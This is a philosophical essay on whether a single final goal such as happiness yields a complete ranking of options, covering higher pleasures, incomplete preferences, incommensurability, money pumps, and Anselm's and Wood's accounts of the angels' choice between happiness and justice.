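The proof needs only three versions, A, B and C, from best to worst. Suppose that 100 evenings of A are better than any number of evenings of C. If A is weakly superior to B, the break is between A and B. If it isn't, then some number of evenings of B, say 5,000, is at least as good as 100 of A. Those 5,000 evenings are therefore better than any number of evenings of C, so B is weakly superior to C, and the break is between B and C. In a longer series, the same reasoning can be repeated from one version to the next until it reaches a break.

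Strong superiority, by contrast, can hold between the best and worst goods in a series even when no good is strongly superior to the next one down. In an example from Arrhenius and Rabinowicz, three goods are worth 5, 3 and 2, and each further copy of a good adds half as much as the copy before, so the totals stay below 10, 6 and 4 however many copies there are. One copy of the best good, worth 5, is therefore better than any number of copies of the worst. But three copies of the middle good, worth 5.25, are better than one copy of the best, and three copies of the worst, worth 3.5, are better than one copy of the middle good. Each good is still weakly superior to the next one down, since two copies of the best good (7.5) are better than any number of copies of the middle one, and two copies of the middle good (4.5) are better than any number of the worst.

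In this example, the value of a copy depends on how many there already are. This violates independence, the principle that replacing part of a whole with something at least as good never makes the whole worse. If independence holds, weak superiority implies strong superiority. Suppose 50 evenings of B are at least as good as one of A. Then 100 evenings of A can be replaced one at a time, so 5,000 of B are at least as good. The same holds for any number of evenings of A, so A is not even weakly superior to B. Someone who believes in higher pleasures and accepts independence must therefore say that, at some point in the series, a single evening with one version is better than a million evenings with a version that lacks one note.

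Giving up independence avoids this, but then extra amounts of the lower pleasure contribute less and less. That is easy to accept for people, who get bored. But Crisp's oyster enjoys its millionth year as much as its first, and if happiness is pleasure, it is hard to explain why the later year should add less to its happiness. Riley thinks a hedonist cannot say that it does, because every unit of pleasure has the same value as every other. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz answer that in a life containing ten equal units, each can account for a tenth of the value, yet an eleventh need not add as much as the sixth did. Their answer shows that the position is consistent, but the oyster's case makes it look unattractive.

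One could also conclude that there are no higher pleasures, and that a long enough life as an oyster would be better than Haydn's. Or one could accept the weak break and decide that weak superiority is less dramatic than it sounds, since a weakly superior good can be only slightly better. In 2005 Arrhenius and Rabinowicz could not agree on which to prefer and left the choice to the reader. Denying that the ordering is complete does not remove the problem, because they prove a similar result for orderings with unranked pairs. In that version, the break is a step where no amount of the next good is better than a certain amount of the better one.

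By 2015 they thought the answer might depend on the kind of good. It is hard to believe that some number of experiences could be better than any number of very slightly less intense ones. So if happiness is pleasure and the steps are steps of intensity, higher pleasures are hard to believe in. They are easier to believe in if happiness includes things like achievement and understanding. Removing notes from a melody one by one eventually destroys it, and a person who cares about understanding music may reasonably think that no amount of listening to what remains would make up for the loss, even if she can't say which note made the difference.

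## Does a single final goal put all wants in one order?

An agent that wants only happiness can rank all its options if happiness is a single quantity, every option contains a definite amount of it, and the agent knows those amounts. If its desires also follow its judgements, its wants will have the same order. Having a single final goal does not guarantee any of these conditions.

If Ruth does not know how much happiness each possible life contains, the lives still have an order, but her wants may not match it. She can still rank the lives by expected happiness if she has a definite probability for each possible amount. A life might also contain no definite amount of happiness, just as there may be no exact number of clouds in the sky. And if happiness has several parts instead of being one quantity, whether the lives form a single order depends on how the parts combine. The three conditions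 are sufficient but not necessary, since a rule giving one part lexical priority over the others would also rank every pair of lives. But wanting happiness does not by itself supply a rule for combining its parts.

### A ranking and a measure of strength

Even a complete ordering doesn't determine how much more the agent wants one thing than another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives the example of someone for whom oatmeal is clearly a better breakfast than cereal, although nobody could say how much better. If Ruth ranks teaching above the choir and the choir above staying at home, the scores 3, 2, 1 and the scores 100, 2, 1 both represent her ranking correctly.

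In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed how to get more informative scores from an agent's preferences among gambles. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) lists the axioms in a standard form. Completeness and transitivity together require the preferences to form a complete ordering. Independence means that if an agent prefers one gamble to another, mixing each with the same chance of some third thing does not change the preference. Continuity means that if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y and another is worse. If an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms, there is a scale on which it always prefers the gamble with the higher expected score.

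To build the scale for Ruth, we score teaching as 1 and staying at home as 0. We then offer her a choice between the choir for certain and a gamble that gives her teaching with probability p and otherwise leaves her at home. If she is indifferent when p is 0.7, the choir scores 0.7. The step from home to the choir is therefore more than twice the step from the choir to teaching. We could choose a different zero and unit, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do for temperature, but the ratio between the steps would stay the same.

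These scores measure which risks Ruth will take and need not match the amounts of happiness. Suppose home, choir and teaching contained 0, 50 and 100 units of happiness. Her indifference at 0.7 would then show that she is cautious about gambling with happiness, not that the choir contains 70 units. The axioms also cannot prove that an agent with one final goal has a complete ordering, because completeness is one of the axioms.

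### One goal with several parts

When we compare two things, we compare them in some respect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that one career might be clearly better than another for financial security, yet the two might be impossible to rank for the sense of purpose they bring. Ruth's final goal settles the respect in which she compares lives, since she asks only which would be happier. But that question may not always have an answer. Someone who cares only about health might find no answer to whether a person with bad knees and excellent lungs is healthier than one with the reverse. The philosopher Ruth Chang suggests, with Mill in mind, that some things may be impossible to rank even by a single value if that value has both quantity and quality.

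Aristotle's readers have argued for sixty years about whether his idea of happiness has parts in this way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Ethics*, he assumes that it is fairly easy to list good things, such as friends, pleasure, health and honour, but hard to say which are more desirable. He looks for a highest good, a final goal for which people want all other goods. Everyone agrees to call it *eudaimonia*, usually translated as "happiness".

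Hardie (1965), in *The Final Good in Aristotle's Ethics*, argues that Aristotle conflated two conceptions of this highest good. A dominant end is one object a person pursues above everything else, as Disraeli pursued political success and Henry James the art of the novel. An inclusive end is a plan for achieving, in some orderly combination, many things the person wants independently. Hardie thinks Aristotle glimpsed the inclusive end but officially chose a dominant one, philosophical contemplation. He considers this a mistake, because losing everything else one wants would be too great a sacrifice "even for philosophy".

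Ackrill (1980), in *Aristotle on Eudaimonia*, defends the inclusive reading of most of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, on which happiness is the most final end because it includes all the other final ends. He argues that a person can want an activity both for its own sake and for the sake of happiness, because such activities are parts of happiness, as putting is part of playing golf.

Ackrill also appeals to Aristotle's argument that the human good depends on the characteristic work of human beings, which is a life guided by reason. Since reason guides people's feelings and actions as well as their theories, Ackrill concludes that the human good must involve all the virtues, not just theoretical wisdom. Baker (2021) replies in *A Monistic Conclusion to Aristotle's Ergon Argument* that Ackrill assumes functioning well as a human being is the same as the human good. If the human good is instead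 the best thing a human being can achieve, Aristotle can consistently limit it to the exercise of the best virtue.

Richard Kraut also defends a version of the dominant reading in a 1989 book. Reece explains in *From the Dilemmatic Problem to the Conjunctive Problem of Happiness* that Kraut denies that the *Ethics* contradicts itself. Kraut thinks Aristotle consistently identifies happiness with contemplation, and includes courage and justice in the happy life because they promote contemplation. Other defenders of the dominant reading think that just and courageous acts are for the sake of contemplation in a different way, for example by approximating it.

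On the dominant reading, an agent could rank lives by how much contemplation they contain, if contemplation comes in amounts. But Hardie quotes a passage from another of Aristotle's works that casts doubt on this ranking. Aristotle says that a little knowledge of the heavens is more pleasant than a great deal of knowledge about the earth, just as a half-glimpse of someone we love is more delightful than a leisurely view of other things. He adds that earthly knowledge is more certain and more complete. So even a person devoted entirely to knowledge could have to choose between nobler objects and better understood ones.

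The inclusive reading creates many more choices of this kind. Aquinas thought that particular goods usually each have something the others lack. When two lives differ in this way, the agent needs to know how much of one good makes up for the loss of another. Ackrill complains that Aristotle "does not tell us how to combine or relate" good action and contemplation. Defenders of the inclusive reading often say that contemplation deserves special attention when that is reasonable, but this doesn't settle how much of another good to give up for it. Hardie says that people have to work out "a system of priorities" for themselves, and cites Aristotle's remark that it is sometimes difficult to decide what to choose and what to give up for it.

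### Two lives and an unsettled weight

Suppose that a life's happiness is w times its enjoyment plus (1 − w) times its understanding. Ruth has thought hard about clear cases, but they show only that w is from 0.3 to 0.7. She is choosing between a life of touring with a choir (A), a life of studying how music works (B), and a life spent mainly on the choir's committee (C).

| | Enjoyment | Understanding | Happiness if w = 0.3 | Happiness if w = 0.7 |
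|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: touring | 8 | 3 | 4.5 | 6.5 |
| B: studying | 4 | 6 | 5.4 | 4.6 |
| C: committee | 3 | 2 | 2.3 | 2.7 |

A and B are both better than C whatever w is, since each has more enjoyment and more understanding. A's happiness is 8w + 3(1 − w) = 3 + 5w, and B's is 4w + 6(1 − w) = 6 − 2w. So A is better than B only if w is above 3/7, or about 0.43. The range includes values on both sides of that point.

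A and B are not equal. Suppose the choir hires a better cook and A improves to (8.5, 3). The improved life is better than A at every value of w in the range, so if A and B were equal, it would also be better than B. But it is better than B only if w is above 0.4, so the choice is still unsettled. A would need more than 11 points of enjoyment to beat B across the whole range.

Learning more about happiness can settle how Ruth ranks A and B. If she discovers that w is at least 0.5, A comes first, because its happiness is then at least 5.5 and B's is at most 5. But learning more can also undo a ranking. Suppose Ruth settles on w = 0.6, so that A scores 6 and B scores 4.8, and then realises that friendship is a third part of happiness. Touring (A) would give her 0 points of friendship, and studying (B) would give her 5. If friendship has a weight v between 0 and 0.4, and the weights of the other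 two parts shrink in proportion, A scores 6(1 − v) and B scores 4.8(1 − v) + 5v. A is ahead only if v is below about 0.19. Until Ruth knows more about v, she can no longer rank A and B, even though she understands happiness better than before.

The range of weights could mean two things. There might be a true value of w that Ruth does not know. In that case one of the two lives is happier, unless w is exactly 3/7, and she can use probabilities to choose between them. If she thinks every value from 0.3 to 0.7 is equally likely, the average is 0.5, and A has an expected score of 5.5 against B's 5. (This assumes that a point of happiness means the same at every value of w, which raises the problem of finding the right k again.) Alternatively, happiness itself might not have an exact value of w, in which case there is nothing for her to assign probabilities to.

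### Rankings that hold under every weighting

Ruth can still rank many options without an exact weight. She can count X as at least as good as Y when X scores at least as high as Y on every admissible weighting. This relation meets the main condition on an ordering, because if X never scores lower than Y and Y never scores lower than Z, X never scores lower than Z. But it leaves two options unranked when the weightings disagree about which scores higher. In her example with two constituents, she only has to check w = 0.3 and w = 0.7, because each life's score changes at a constant rate as w rises, so a life that is ahead at both ends of the range is ahead everywhere in between.

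Aumann (1962) extended this idea to gambles in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, which develops a theory parallel to von Neumann and Morgenstern's for agents that cannot compare every pair of options. In such a theory, a set of scores can rank options correctly wherever the agent has a preference, but also rank options the agent cannot compare. Scoring Ruth's lives at w = 0.5, for example, correctly puts A and B above C, but it also puts A above B, though she does not prefer A to B. Aumann (1964) corrected one of the theorems, which was false as stated. It holds if a finite number of linear functions define the ordering, as the scores at the two ends of the range do for Ruth.

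Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, use a family of scoring functions instead. They prove that if an agent's preferences satisfy the standard axioms other than completeness, then for some such family, the agent weakly prefers one gamble to another exactly when every function in the family gives the first at least as high an expected score. Their proof requires the possible prizes to form a compact metric space, as any finite list of prizes does. The agent's preferences determine the family, up to differences that would not affect any ranking.

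The theorem helps with a puzzle from the philosopher Caspar Hare. A+ and B+ are A and B with half a point of enjoyment added to each, and a fair coin decides which life Ruth gets. Under the first plan she gets A+ if it lands heads and B+ if it lands tails. Under the second she gets B if heads and A if tails. Whichever way the coin lands, she cannot rank the two plans' results against each other. Yet the first plan guarantees her one of the improved lives, and Hare argues that she should take it. The method of Dubra and colleagues supports his conclusion. Averaged over the coin toss, the first plan offers 6.5 points of enjoyment and 4.5 of understanding, and the second offers 6 and 4.5, so the first has the higher expected score on every weighting.

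Ruth must still choose between A and B. The economist Amartya Sen distinguishes an *optimal* option, which is at least as good as every alternative, from a *maximal* one, which is not worse than any alternative. A and B are both maximal, because no option is better than either, but neither is optimal, because neither is at least as good as the other. If only an optimal choice can be justified, Ruth has no justified choice. Sen holds that a maximal choice is enough. This seems right, because refusing to choose could leave her with C, which is worse than both. Choosing a maximal option also differs from settling for a life that is merely happy enough, since Ruth would still reject any life she could see was less happy than another available one.

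But an option can be maximal and still look like a poor choice. Suppose a fourth life, D, contains 5 points of enjoyment and 5 of understanding, so it scores 5 on every weighting. A beats D if w is above 0.4, and B beats D if w is below 0.5. Neither beats D across the whole range, so D is maximal. Yet whatever w is, A or B is better than D. The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a stricter rule that would exclude D, because it permits only options that score highest on at least one admissible weighting. If w has a true value that Ruth cannot find out, D may still be a sensible cautious choice, because its score of 5 is better than the worst score of either A or B.

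### Incommensurability, parity or vagueness?

The small-improvement argument aims to show that some gaps are real. Its best-known example, which comes from the philosopher Joseph Raz, concerns a person who could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist:

1. The legal career is neither better nor worse than the musical one.
2. A slightly improved legal career is better than the original legal career.
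3. The improved legal career is not better than the musical one.
4. If the two original careers were equally good, anything better than one would be better than the other.
5. So the two original careers are not equally good, and by premise 1 neither is better.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces a version of this argument, about preferences rather than values, to the 1950s. Leonard Savage hinted at the idea in 1954, and R. Duncan Luce presented the argument in 1958, crediting it to Howard Raiffa.

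The obvious way to resist the argument is to deny that anyone knows premise 1. Someone who has forgotten the exact weights of two suitcases might be unable to say which is heavier, even after a sock is added to one of them. She would not conclude that the suitcases differ in weight but neither is heavier. If happiness has an exact but unknown w, Ruth is in the same position. The argument therefore shows that she should not treat A and B as equal, but it cannot rule out ignorance as the reason she finds them hard to rank. Ignorance is a less convincing explanation when someone knows both options very well. A musician who has spent ten years in each career may still find that neither was better, and it is unclear what fact she could be missing.

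Raz concludes that the careers are incommensurable, which means that neither is better and they are not equally good. He also gives a reason why an agent that seeks only happiness might be better off with gaps in its ranking. Suppose someone offers Ruth a large sum to spend a month away from her husband. Many people would find the offer insulting, and Raz thinks this is because being a companion partly consists in refusing to weigh companionship against money. Someone who takes the money need not be irrational, but he has chosen a life without that kind of relationship. If Raz is right and such companionship is part of happiness, an agent that could put a price on everything could not have that part of happiness. Chang objects that this makes incommensurability depend on which social conventions a person takes part in. That seems less of a problem for Ruth, who lives among people with those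 conventions.

In *The possibility of parity*, Chang (2002) accepts the small-improvement argument but not the conclusion that the options cannot be compared. She argues that two things can be better, worse, equal or "on a par", which is a fourth way to compare. Her example is whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative. Neither seems more creative than the other, and their work is too different for them to be exactly equal. She then considers a series of sculptors that begins with Michelangelo, each slightly less creative than the one before, and ends with someone clearly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is therefore comparable with the last sculptor. Chang thinks that a small difference of a single kind cannot make two comparable people incomparable, so Mozart must be comparable with everyone in the series, including Michelangelo.

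Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that Chang's argument depends on the vagueness of "comparable". Removing one grain never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, but it does not follow that a single grain is a heap. Similarly, each step from one sculptor to the next may seem to preserve comparability even though comparability fails somewhere along the series. This objection is strong because the argument's only support for the claim that the steps preserve comparability is that they are small.

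John Broome thinks that vagueness explains the gaps themselves. On his view it is neither true nor false that the legal career is better, as it may be neither true nor false that a man with thinning hair is bald. He argues that real incommensurability would conflict with vagueness. Suppose the legal career improves step by step, from clearly worse than the musical one to clearly better. If Raz is right, there is a zone in the middle where neither career is better and they are not equal. Since "better" is vague, the upper edge of this zone should be blurred. Near that edge, it should be false that the musical career is better, but neither true nor false that the legal one is. Broome's "collapsing principle" says that if it is false that A is better than B, and not false that B is better than A, then B is better than A. The legal career would then already be better, so the edge would not be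 blurred. Broome concludes that "better" is vague and that there is no such zone.

The weak point is the collapsing principle, to which critics have produced many counterexamples. *Incommensurability and Vagueness* also questions Broome's argument, and describes a model in which vagueness and incommensurability coexist. Ruth's example suggests how they could. There might be no exact w, and it might also be vague where the range of admissible weights begins and ends. Which life is happier would definitely differ between w = 0.4 and w = 0.5, but it would be unclear whether a weight near 0.3 was admissible at all.

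The dispute affects what is missing from the ordering of an agent that wants only happiness. If Raz or Chang is right, neither A nor B is at least as good as the other, so the ordering is incomplete. If Broome is right, every way of making "happier" precise gives a complete ordering, but these orderings disagree about A and B, and nothing in the meaning of "happier" selects one of them. Chang's view makes the biggest difference to the choice. She holds that a choice is rational only if the options compare in some positive way, which A and B do if they are on a par but not if they are incomparable. On Sen's view, Ruth may take either life under all three explanations.

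### Can gaps in a ranking make an agent exploitable?

Some philosophers argue that a rational agent cannot leave such gaps, because someone could exploit them. Suppose Ruth has the touring life A, and an exploiter offers to swap it for B. She does not rank A above B, so she accepts. The exploiter then offers to swap back for a fee that lowers her enjoyment by 0.1 points, which would give her A−, or (7.9, 3). She cannot rank A− against B either, so she may accept again and end up with a life definitely worse than A. Philosophers call such a scheme a money pump.

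Gustafsson points out that this version does not force Ruth to lose anything. She is free to keep B, and then the exploiter has merely exchanged one life for another. He also thinks that a rational agent would refuse the first swap as a precaution, since it could lead to something worse than A and could not lead to anything better. But he designs a scheme that works against an agent that takes this precaution. Let A−− be A after two fees and B− be B after one. Ruth knows in advance that she will face up to four choices:

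1. Take A− and stop, or go on.
2. Take A−− and stop, or go on.
3. Take B and stop, or go on.
4. Take A or B−.

She works backwards from the fourth choice, where she might take either option because she cannot rank A against B−. At the third choice she would therefore take B as a precaution, since going on could leave her with B−, which is worse, and could not get her anything better. That makes the second choice one between A−− and B, and again she might take either. So at the first choice she takes A− at once, since going on could leave her with A−−, which is worse, and could not get her anything better. She has paid a fee, although she could have kept A for free by going on at the first three choices and taking A at the fourth.

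Gustafsson concludes that rational preferences are complete, though he does not mean that anyone must already have an opinion about every pair of options. A calculator can work out the sum of any two numbers without having stored it, and he thinks a complete ranking could work in the same way. He also holds that it does not matter whether Ruth will ever meet such an exploiter, because preferences that force an agent to behave irrationally in even one possible situation are irrational in every situation.

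The essay *There are no coherence theorems* objects that conclusions like this are not theorems. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved what follows from their axioms, but a money-pump argument for an axiom needs substantive assumptions about rational choice, and these may be false. The most doubtful assumption here is that Ruth's permissible choices at any point depend only on the options still open to her. Suppose instead that she never takes an option worse than one she has already turned down. If she has turned down B at the third choice, she will not take B− at the fourth, so she can safely continue. If she has turned down A− at the first, she will not take A−− at the second. She can end up only with A or B, and she pays no fee.

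Gustafsson thinks this gives too much importance to the past. By the fourth choice B is gone, and he regards having passed it up as a sunk cost, like money already spent on a bad film. He also argues that agents who stick to earlier plans face other difficulties. But Ruth's rule does not require her to sacrifice anything for the sake of the past, because at the fourth choice she takes A, which she does not think is worse than B−. She uses her memory only to decide between options that her ranking leaves open, and so avoids a result she definitely considers worse.

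A related objection is that it seems odd for Ruth to pay a fee to avoid B− if she is certain that she would take A at the fourth choice, since she could get B− only by choosing it. Gustafsson replies that whether it is rational to go on cannot depend on what she will choose later, and that his argument makes no assumption about what she expects. But what she expects does seem relevant, since a person who is sure she will not drink at a party has less reason to stay away from it than a person who might.

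The money-pump argument therefore does not show that an agent with one final goal must rank everything. Broome adds that a person who has changed her mind and disowns her earlier choice may rationally end up worse off than she could have been. Endorsing both choices at once would be puzzling. If Ruth swaps touring for studying and later pays to go back to touring, she may have come to think that enjoyment matters more than she had supposed.

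Even if the argument succeeded, it would not settle which ordering Ruth should have. She would be equally protected by w = 0.5, which puts touring first, and by w = 0.4, which puts studying first by giving A a score of 5 and B a score of 5.2. If nothing about happiness favours one of these weights over the other, two agents could want different lives even though they had the same final goal, understood it equally well and had complete rankings of the options.

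## What changes if the agent also wants justice for its own sake?

Agents that share one final goal can end up wanting different lives, but each of their wants still derives from that goal. In chapter 14 of *On the Fall of the Devil*, Anselm gives his angel a will for justice as well as a will for happiness. The will for justice inclines the angel to will what it ought because it ought, whether or not doing so benefits the angel. For the first time, the angel can have a reason to turn down a happiness it knows is greater.

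### Why one will is not enough

Anselm opens the chapter by reversing the thought experiment and imagining an angel with only the will for justice. This angel would will what is fitting, but in Haratine's translation, Anselm denies that its will would be just, since it had received no other will and could will nothing else. For the same reason, the angel that wants only happiness is neither just nor unjust. Anselm's complaint about that angel is therefore that God gave it only one goal, not that happiness is a low or selfish goal. If God gives an angel a single goal, even the best one, its acts are God's work and not its own.

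In his dialogue *On Truth*, Anselm defines justice as rightness of will that someone preserves for its own sake. Brower explains that a will has an object and a motive, and that justice requires both to be right. Suppose the choir pays Ruth £300 too much by mistake. If she returns the extra money only because the treasurer is sure to notice, she does the right thing for her own comfort. She acts justly if she returns it because it isn't hers.

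God therefore gives the angel both wills. The added justice "tempers" the will for happiness, curbing its excess without removing its power to go too far. The angel's desire for happiness still makes it able to go beyond the limits of justice, but it does not want to, because it wants to be happy justly. Likewise, Ruth is able to keep the £300. If she weren't, she would deserve no credit for honesty.

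Having two wills does not obviously make an agent free. Ruth might want both tea and coffee, and the stronger want might determine her choice just as a single want would. Anselm must also claim that neither inclination, nor the balance between them, determines what the angel does. An agent with one goal can have open choices too, as Ruth did between touring and studying. But it would choose either life for the sake of happiness, so it would have no opportunity to be just or unjust until it also had the second will.

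### The choice the angels faced

According to Anselm, God offered all the angels the gift of perseverance, which would have kept them in justice. The devil lacked it because he did not accept it. Wood illustrates this with a man who offers a friend a horse. If the friend refuses, the man has offered the horse but not given it.

In chapter 4 the student says that we will only what we think is just or advantageous. The devil cannot have sinned by willing justice, so he must have willed an advantage that he did not have and, in Brower's translation, "ought not to have willed at that time". In chapter 6 the good angels prefer the justice they have to the extra advantage they lack. Anselm says that, as far as their own will was concerned, they lost that advantage for the sake of justice. When God later rewarded them with it, they no longer lacked any advantage. They then became unable to sin,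 because an angel can abandon justice only by willing an advantage it does not have.

The good angels obeyed even though they expected to be worse off. If they had expected the reward, obedience would have been a way to become happier, and an angel that wanted only happiness would have obeyed too. Their choice would then not have revealed a second final goal. So Anselm needs the good angels to be ignorant of the reward, just as he needs the devil to be ignorant of the punishment.

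The angel cannot lose the will for happiness, which belongs to its nature, but it can lose the will for justice, which Anselm calls "separable" in Haratine's translation. A creature that abandons justice cannot get it back by its own efforts, and from then on it does everything for the sake of happiness. The fallen devil is therefore back in the position of the angel that wants only happiness, except that Anselm blames him for being there. Adding the will for justice makes the agent's goals less stable, because it can now act in a way that destroys one of them.

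### Is justice a separate end or only a limit?

Scholars disagree about whether the will for justice gives the angel something new to aim at or only restrains its pursuit of happiness. If it only restrains that pursuit, Anselm could still be a eudaimonist, someone who holds that people ultimately will everything for the sake of their own happiness.

Brower reads Anselm as having a duty-based theory. On this reading, everything in nature except the will fulfils its purpose by developing fully, so for a plant or a horse, doing what it ought and achieving its own good are the same. The will's purpose is to love the supreme good above everything else and for its own sake. Someone who loves God in order to be happy really loves happiness, because whoever wills a means wills its end. One might object that loving God for the sake of justice also means loving something other than God. Brower's reply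 depends on Anselm's doctrine that God is absolutely simple and therefore identical with justice, whereas nobody's own happiness is identical with God.

On the other side, Katherin Rogers holds that anyone who wills justice wills it as a benefit, even though it can conflict with other benefits. Tomas Ekenberg argues that if justice is in itself good for the person who has it, saying that people want it because it benefits them means little more than that it is good. Both can appeal to Anselm's statement in chapter 12 that nobody wills anything without regarding it as advantageous in some way.

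Haratine objects that these readings turn "for its own sake" into "for the sake of properly restrained happiness", which leaves no real difference between the two wills. Haratine also objects that they treat a result of being just as the reason for it. Ruth may sleep better after returning the £300, but that does not mean she returned it in order to sleep.

Haratine's best evidence is the angel that wants only justice. Rogers concedes that if Anselm had considered such an angel, justice would have to be a separate end, but she denies that he did. Haratine points out that the title and first sentence of chapter 14 both describe one. This seems decisive against the view that justice is *only* a limit, because that angel wills something even though it has no will for happiness that justice could restrain.

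The sentence in chapter 12 is harder to explain. Haratine takes it to mean that nobody *naturally* wills anything without seeing an advantage in it, because Anselm is at that point discussing an angel that has only its natural will. Brower calls the sentence puzzling and suggests that people may consider only what looks advantageous in some way, and then will it purely because it is right. Either reading is possible, though Haratine's adds the word "naturally", which Anselm did not write.

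A separate goal can also limit how far someone pursues another. In Haratine's example, someone eats chocolate because it makes him happy, but eats only so much because he also wants to be healthy for its own sake.

Ekenberg also challenges the standard account of the angel's choice. On that account, when happiness and justice conflict, the angel must choose which inclination to follow, and nothing else determines its choice. Ekenberg argues that this makes Anselm's view of motivation incoherent. He also rejects the main alternative, that the will follows the intellect's judgement, because it does not fit what Anselm says about acting rightly.

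Anselm holds that an angel needs an inclination before it can will anything. It has only two, one for advantage and one for justice, so it seems to need a third to favour one over the other. The best reply to this difficulty is that the angel has a motive whichever way it chooses, but no further motive for acting on that one rather than the other. Anselm accepts this when he says, near the end of the dialogue, that the devil willed as he did only because he willed it.

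### Wood's model of the fall

Wood is not satisfied with that answer. He says that if someone chose a piece of cake over a fortune, we would not accept "he wanted the cake" as an explanation, because the person presumably wanted the fortune much more. The ordinary "hard problem" is to show how the devil's choice could be free and morally significant, and what Wood calls the "harder problem" is to show how it could be rational from the devil's own point of view.

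His model has two goods, the gift of perseverance and the forbidden advantage. Each angel divides a limited resource between them. Wood suggests this resource could be attention, effort or willpower. An indifference curve joins all the combinations that an angel finds equally satisfying, and higher curves mean more satisfaction. A straight line, the consumption constraint, marks the most the angel can have of the two goods together. The angel is most satisfied where this line just touches the highest attainable curve.

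Wood uses diagrams, but the model can also be illustrated with numbers. Suppose an angel has 45 units of attention, each unit of either good takes one unit of attention, and satisfaction is 2√p + √f, where p is the amount of perseverance and f the amount of the forbidden good. Satisfaction is highest, at 12 + 3 = 15, with 36 units of perseverance and 9 of the forbidden good. This matches Wood's assumption that God creates the angels wanting both goods but favouring perseverance.

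God then tells the angels to take less of the forbidden good than they can. Wood represents this command as a second line, the "obedience constraint", on which the angels act as if the forbidden good were more expensive. If they treat its price as double, their best choice is 40 units of perseverance and 2.5 of the forbidden good, for a satisfaction of about 14.2. The good angels choose this combination and accept the lower satisfaction. Satan stays at 15 and falls because he has disobeyed, although he still has more perseverance than forbidden good.

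In the second stage, Satan rejoices at having apparently thwarted God. He dwells on the forbidden good until he wants it more, which makes his indifference curves steeper. If his satisfaction becomes √p + 2√f, his best division is 9 units of perseverance and 36 of the forbidden good. In the third stage his curves turn concave, a shape economists use for addictive goods that a person always wants more of. If his satisfaction becomes p² + 4f², for example, mixtures satisfy him less than extremes, and he puts all 45 units into the forbidden good. Wood allows that the three stages could be logical steps in a single instant.

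| | Perseverance | Forbidden good | Satisfaction by the original preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good angels, after the command | 40 | 2.5 | 14.2 |
| Satan, first stage | 36 | 9 | 15 |
| Satan, second stage | 9 | 36 | 12 |
| Satan, third stage | 0 | 45 | 6.7 |

Only the first stage is an improvement by Satan's original preferences, and by those preferences he ends up much worse off than if he had obeyed. He goes on to the later stages because dwelling on the forbidden good changes his preferences, not because he learns that it is better than he thought. Wood's model therefore explains the first act of disobedience as a rational choice, but it explains Satan's final condition by a change in what he values, and dwelling on a good is not a reason to value it more.

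### Barnwell's objections

*The ‘harder problem’ of the devil’s fall is still a problem* (Barnwell 2017) makes four objections. The first is that the model undermines itself. In Anselm's story the two goods exclude each other, so no angel can have 36 units of one and 9 of the other. Wood suggests that an angel counts as choosing the forbidden good outright once it takes more of that good than of perseverance. But Satan falls in the first stage, when he still has more perseverance than of the other good, so by Wood's rule he falls without having chosen the forbidden good outright.

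Wood could drop that rule, since he also suggests that the angels really can divide their attention, and he defines sin as disobedience. But if the goods exclude each other, Satan can choose only 45 units of perseverance, with a satisfaction of about 13.4, or 45 units of the forbidden good, with a satisfaction of 6.7. With the preferences God gave him, he would do better to choose perseverance. In this version of the model, disobedience gives him more satisfaction only because he can take some of the forbidden good and keep most of the perseverance, which Anselm does not allow. So Barnwell's first objection succeeds against Wood's claim to be following Anselm.

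Barnwell's second objection is that Wood's God still looks like a tyrant, because he punishes Satan for ever for a small excess and for staying exactly where God first put him. Wood added the later stages partly to make the fall more serious. Barnwell replies that if the decline is inevitable after the first stage, Satan is still ultimately punished because of a trivial offence, and if it is not inevitable, Satan has already fallen before the decline begins.

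Part of this is unconvincing. A driver who continues at 40 miles an hour after the limit drops to 30 is doing something wrong, even though he has not changed his speed. And Anselm thought that even the slightest sin deserved eternal separation from God. Barnwell acknowledges this, and says he is only holding Wood to Wood's own view that such a punishment would need explaining. This is a fair objection to Wood, but it has little bearing on whether Satan's choice was rational.

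The third objection is the most important for an agent with two goals. Wood explains Satan's choice by saying that a rational agent always prefers a higher curve. But the good angels choose a lower one, so the model makes them irrational. Wood suggests that they may have expected God to punish disobedience or reward obedience. Barnwell's fourth objection is that this brings back the original hard problem. If the good angels calculated differently from Satan because God made them differently, God is responsible for the fall, and otherwise Satan was unlucky. And if they expected a reward that would put them on a higher curve, it is hard to see how they were tempted or what merit they earned.

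The fourth objection seems right, but the third depends on what the curves measure. If they measure everything the angels care about, the good angels do choose against their own preferences. If they measure only satisfaction, the good angels can be rational, because they also want justice and give up some satisfaction for it. Wood comes close to this when he writes that the good angels forgo benefit and will justice for its own sake.

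But with this answer, the curves no longer explain why one angel obeyed and another did not. Satan could also have given up some satisfaction for justice. The higher curve gives his reason for not doing so, but it doesn't show why he acted on that reason rather than for the sake of justice. Barnwell concludes that we must accept a mystery, hold God partly responsible, or deny that the fall happened. Wood's account is still useful because it shows that Satan could have had an intelligible reason to disobey.

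### Does a single scale turn two goals back into one?

Wood borrows from consumer theory the assumptions that the angels' preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, and that more is always better. He derives none of them from Anselm's account of the two wills. Completeness does not follow even from having a single final goal, and it is harder to justify for an agent with two. Continuity, as economists usually define it, rules out sudden jumps in a ranking. It therefore excludes an angel that gives justice lexical priority over advantage, whose preferences indifference curves could not represent.

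Given these assumptions, a single number can represent the angel's preferences, and the angel acts as if it were maximising that number. It can still have more than one goal. Ruth might care about both her own happiness and her sister's, and trade one for the other at a fixed rate. We could then score each option, but the score would not be something Ruth wants, and she would still help her sister even if it did nothing for her own happiness.

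The two goals become one if the number measures the angel's own happiness, as Wood often says it does. He says that Satan maximises his happiness by disobeying, and that an angel that chose a lower curve would be choosing to be less happy than it could be. If so, perseverance matters to Satan only for the happiness it gives him, and he does exactly what an angel with only the will for happiness would do. The will for justice is then not part of the curves, and has to enter through the decision to treat the obedience constraint as binding. So Wood has to appeal to the second will to explain the good angels, but not to explain Satan.

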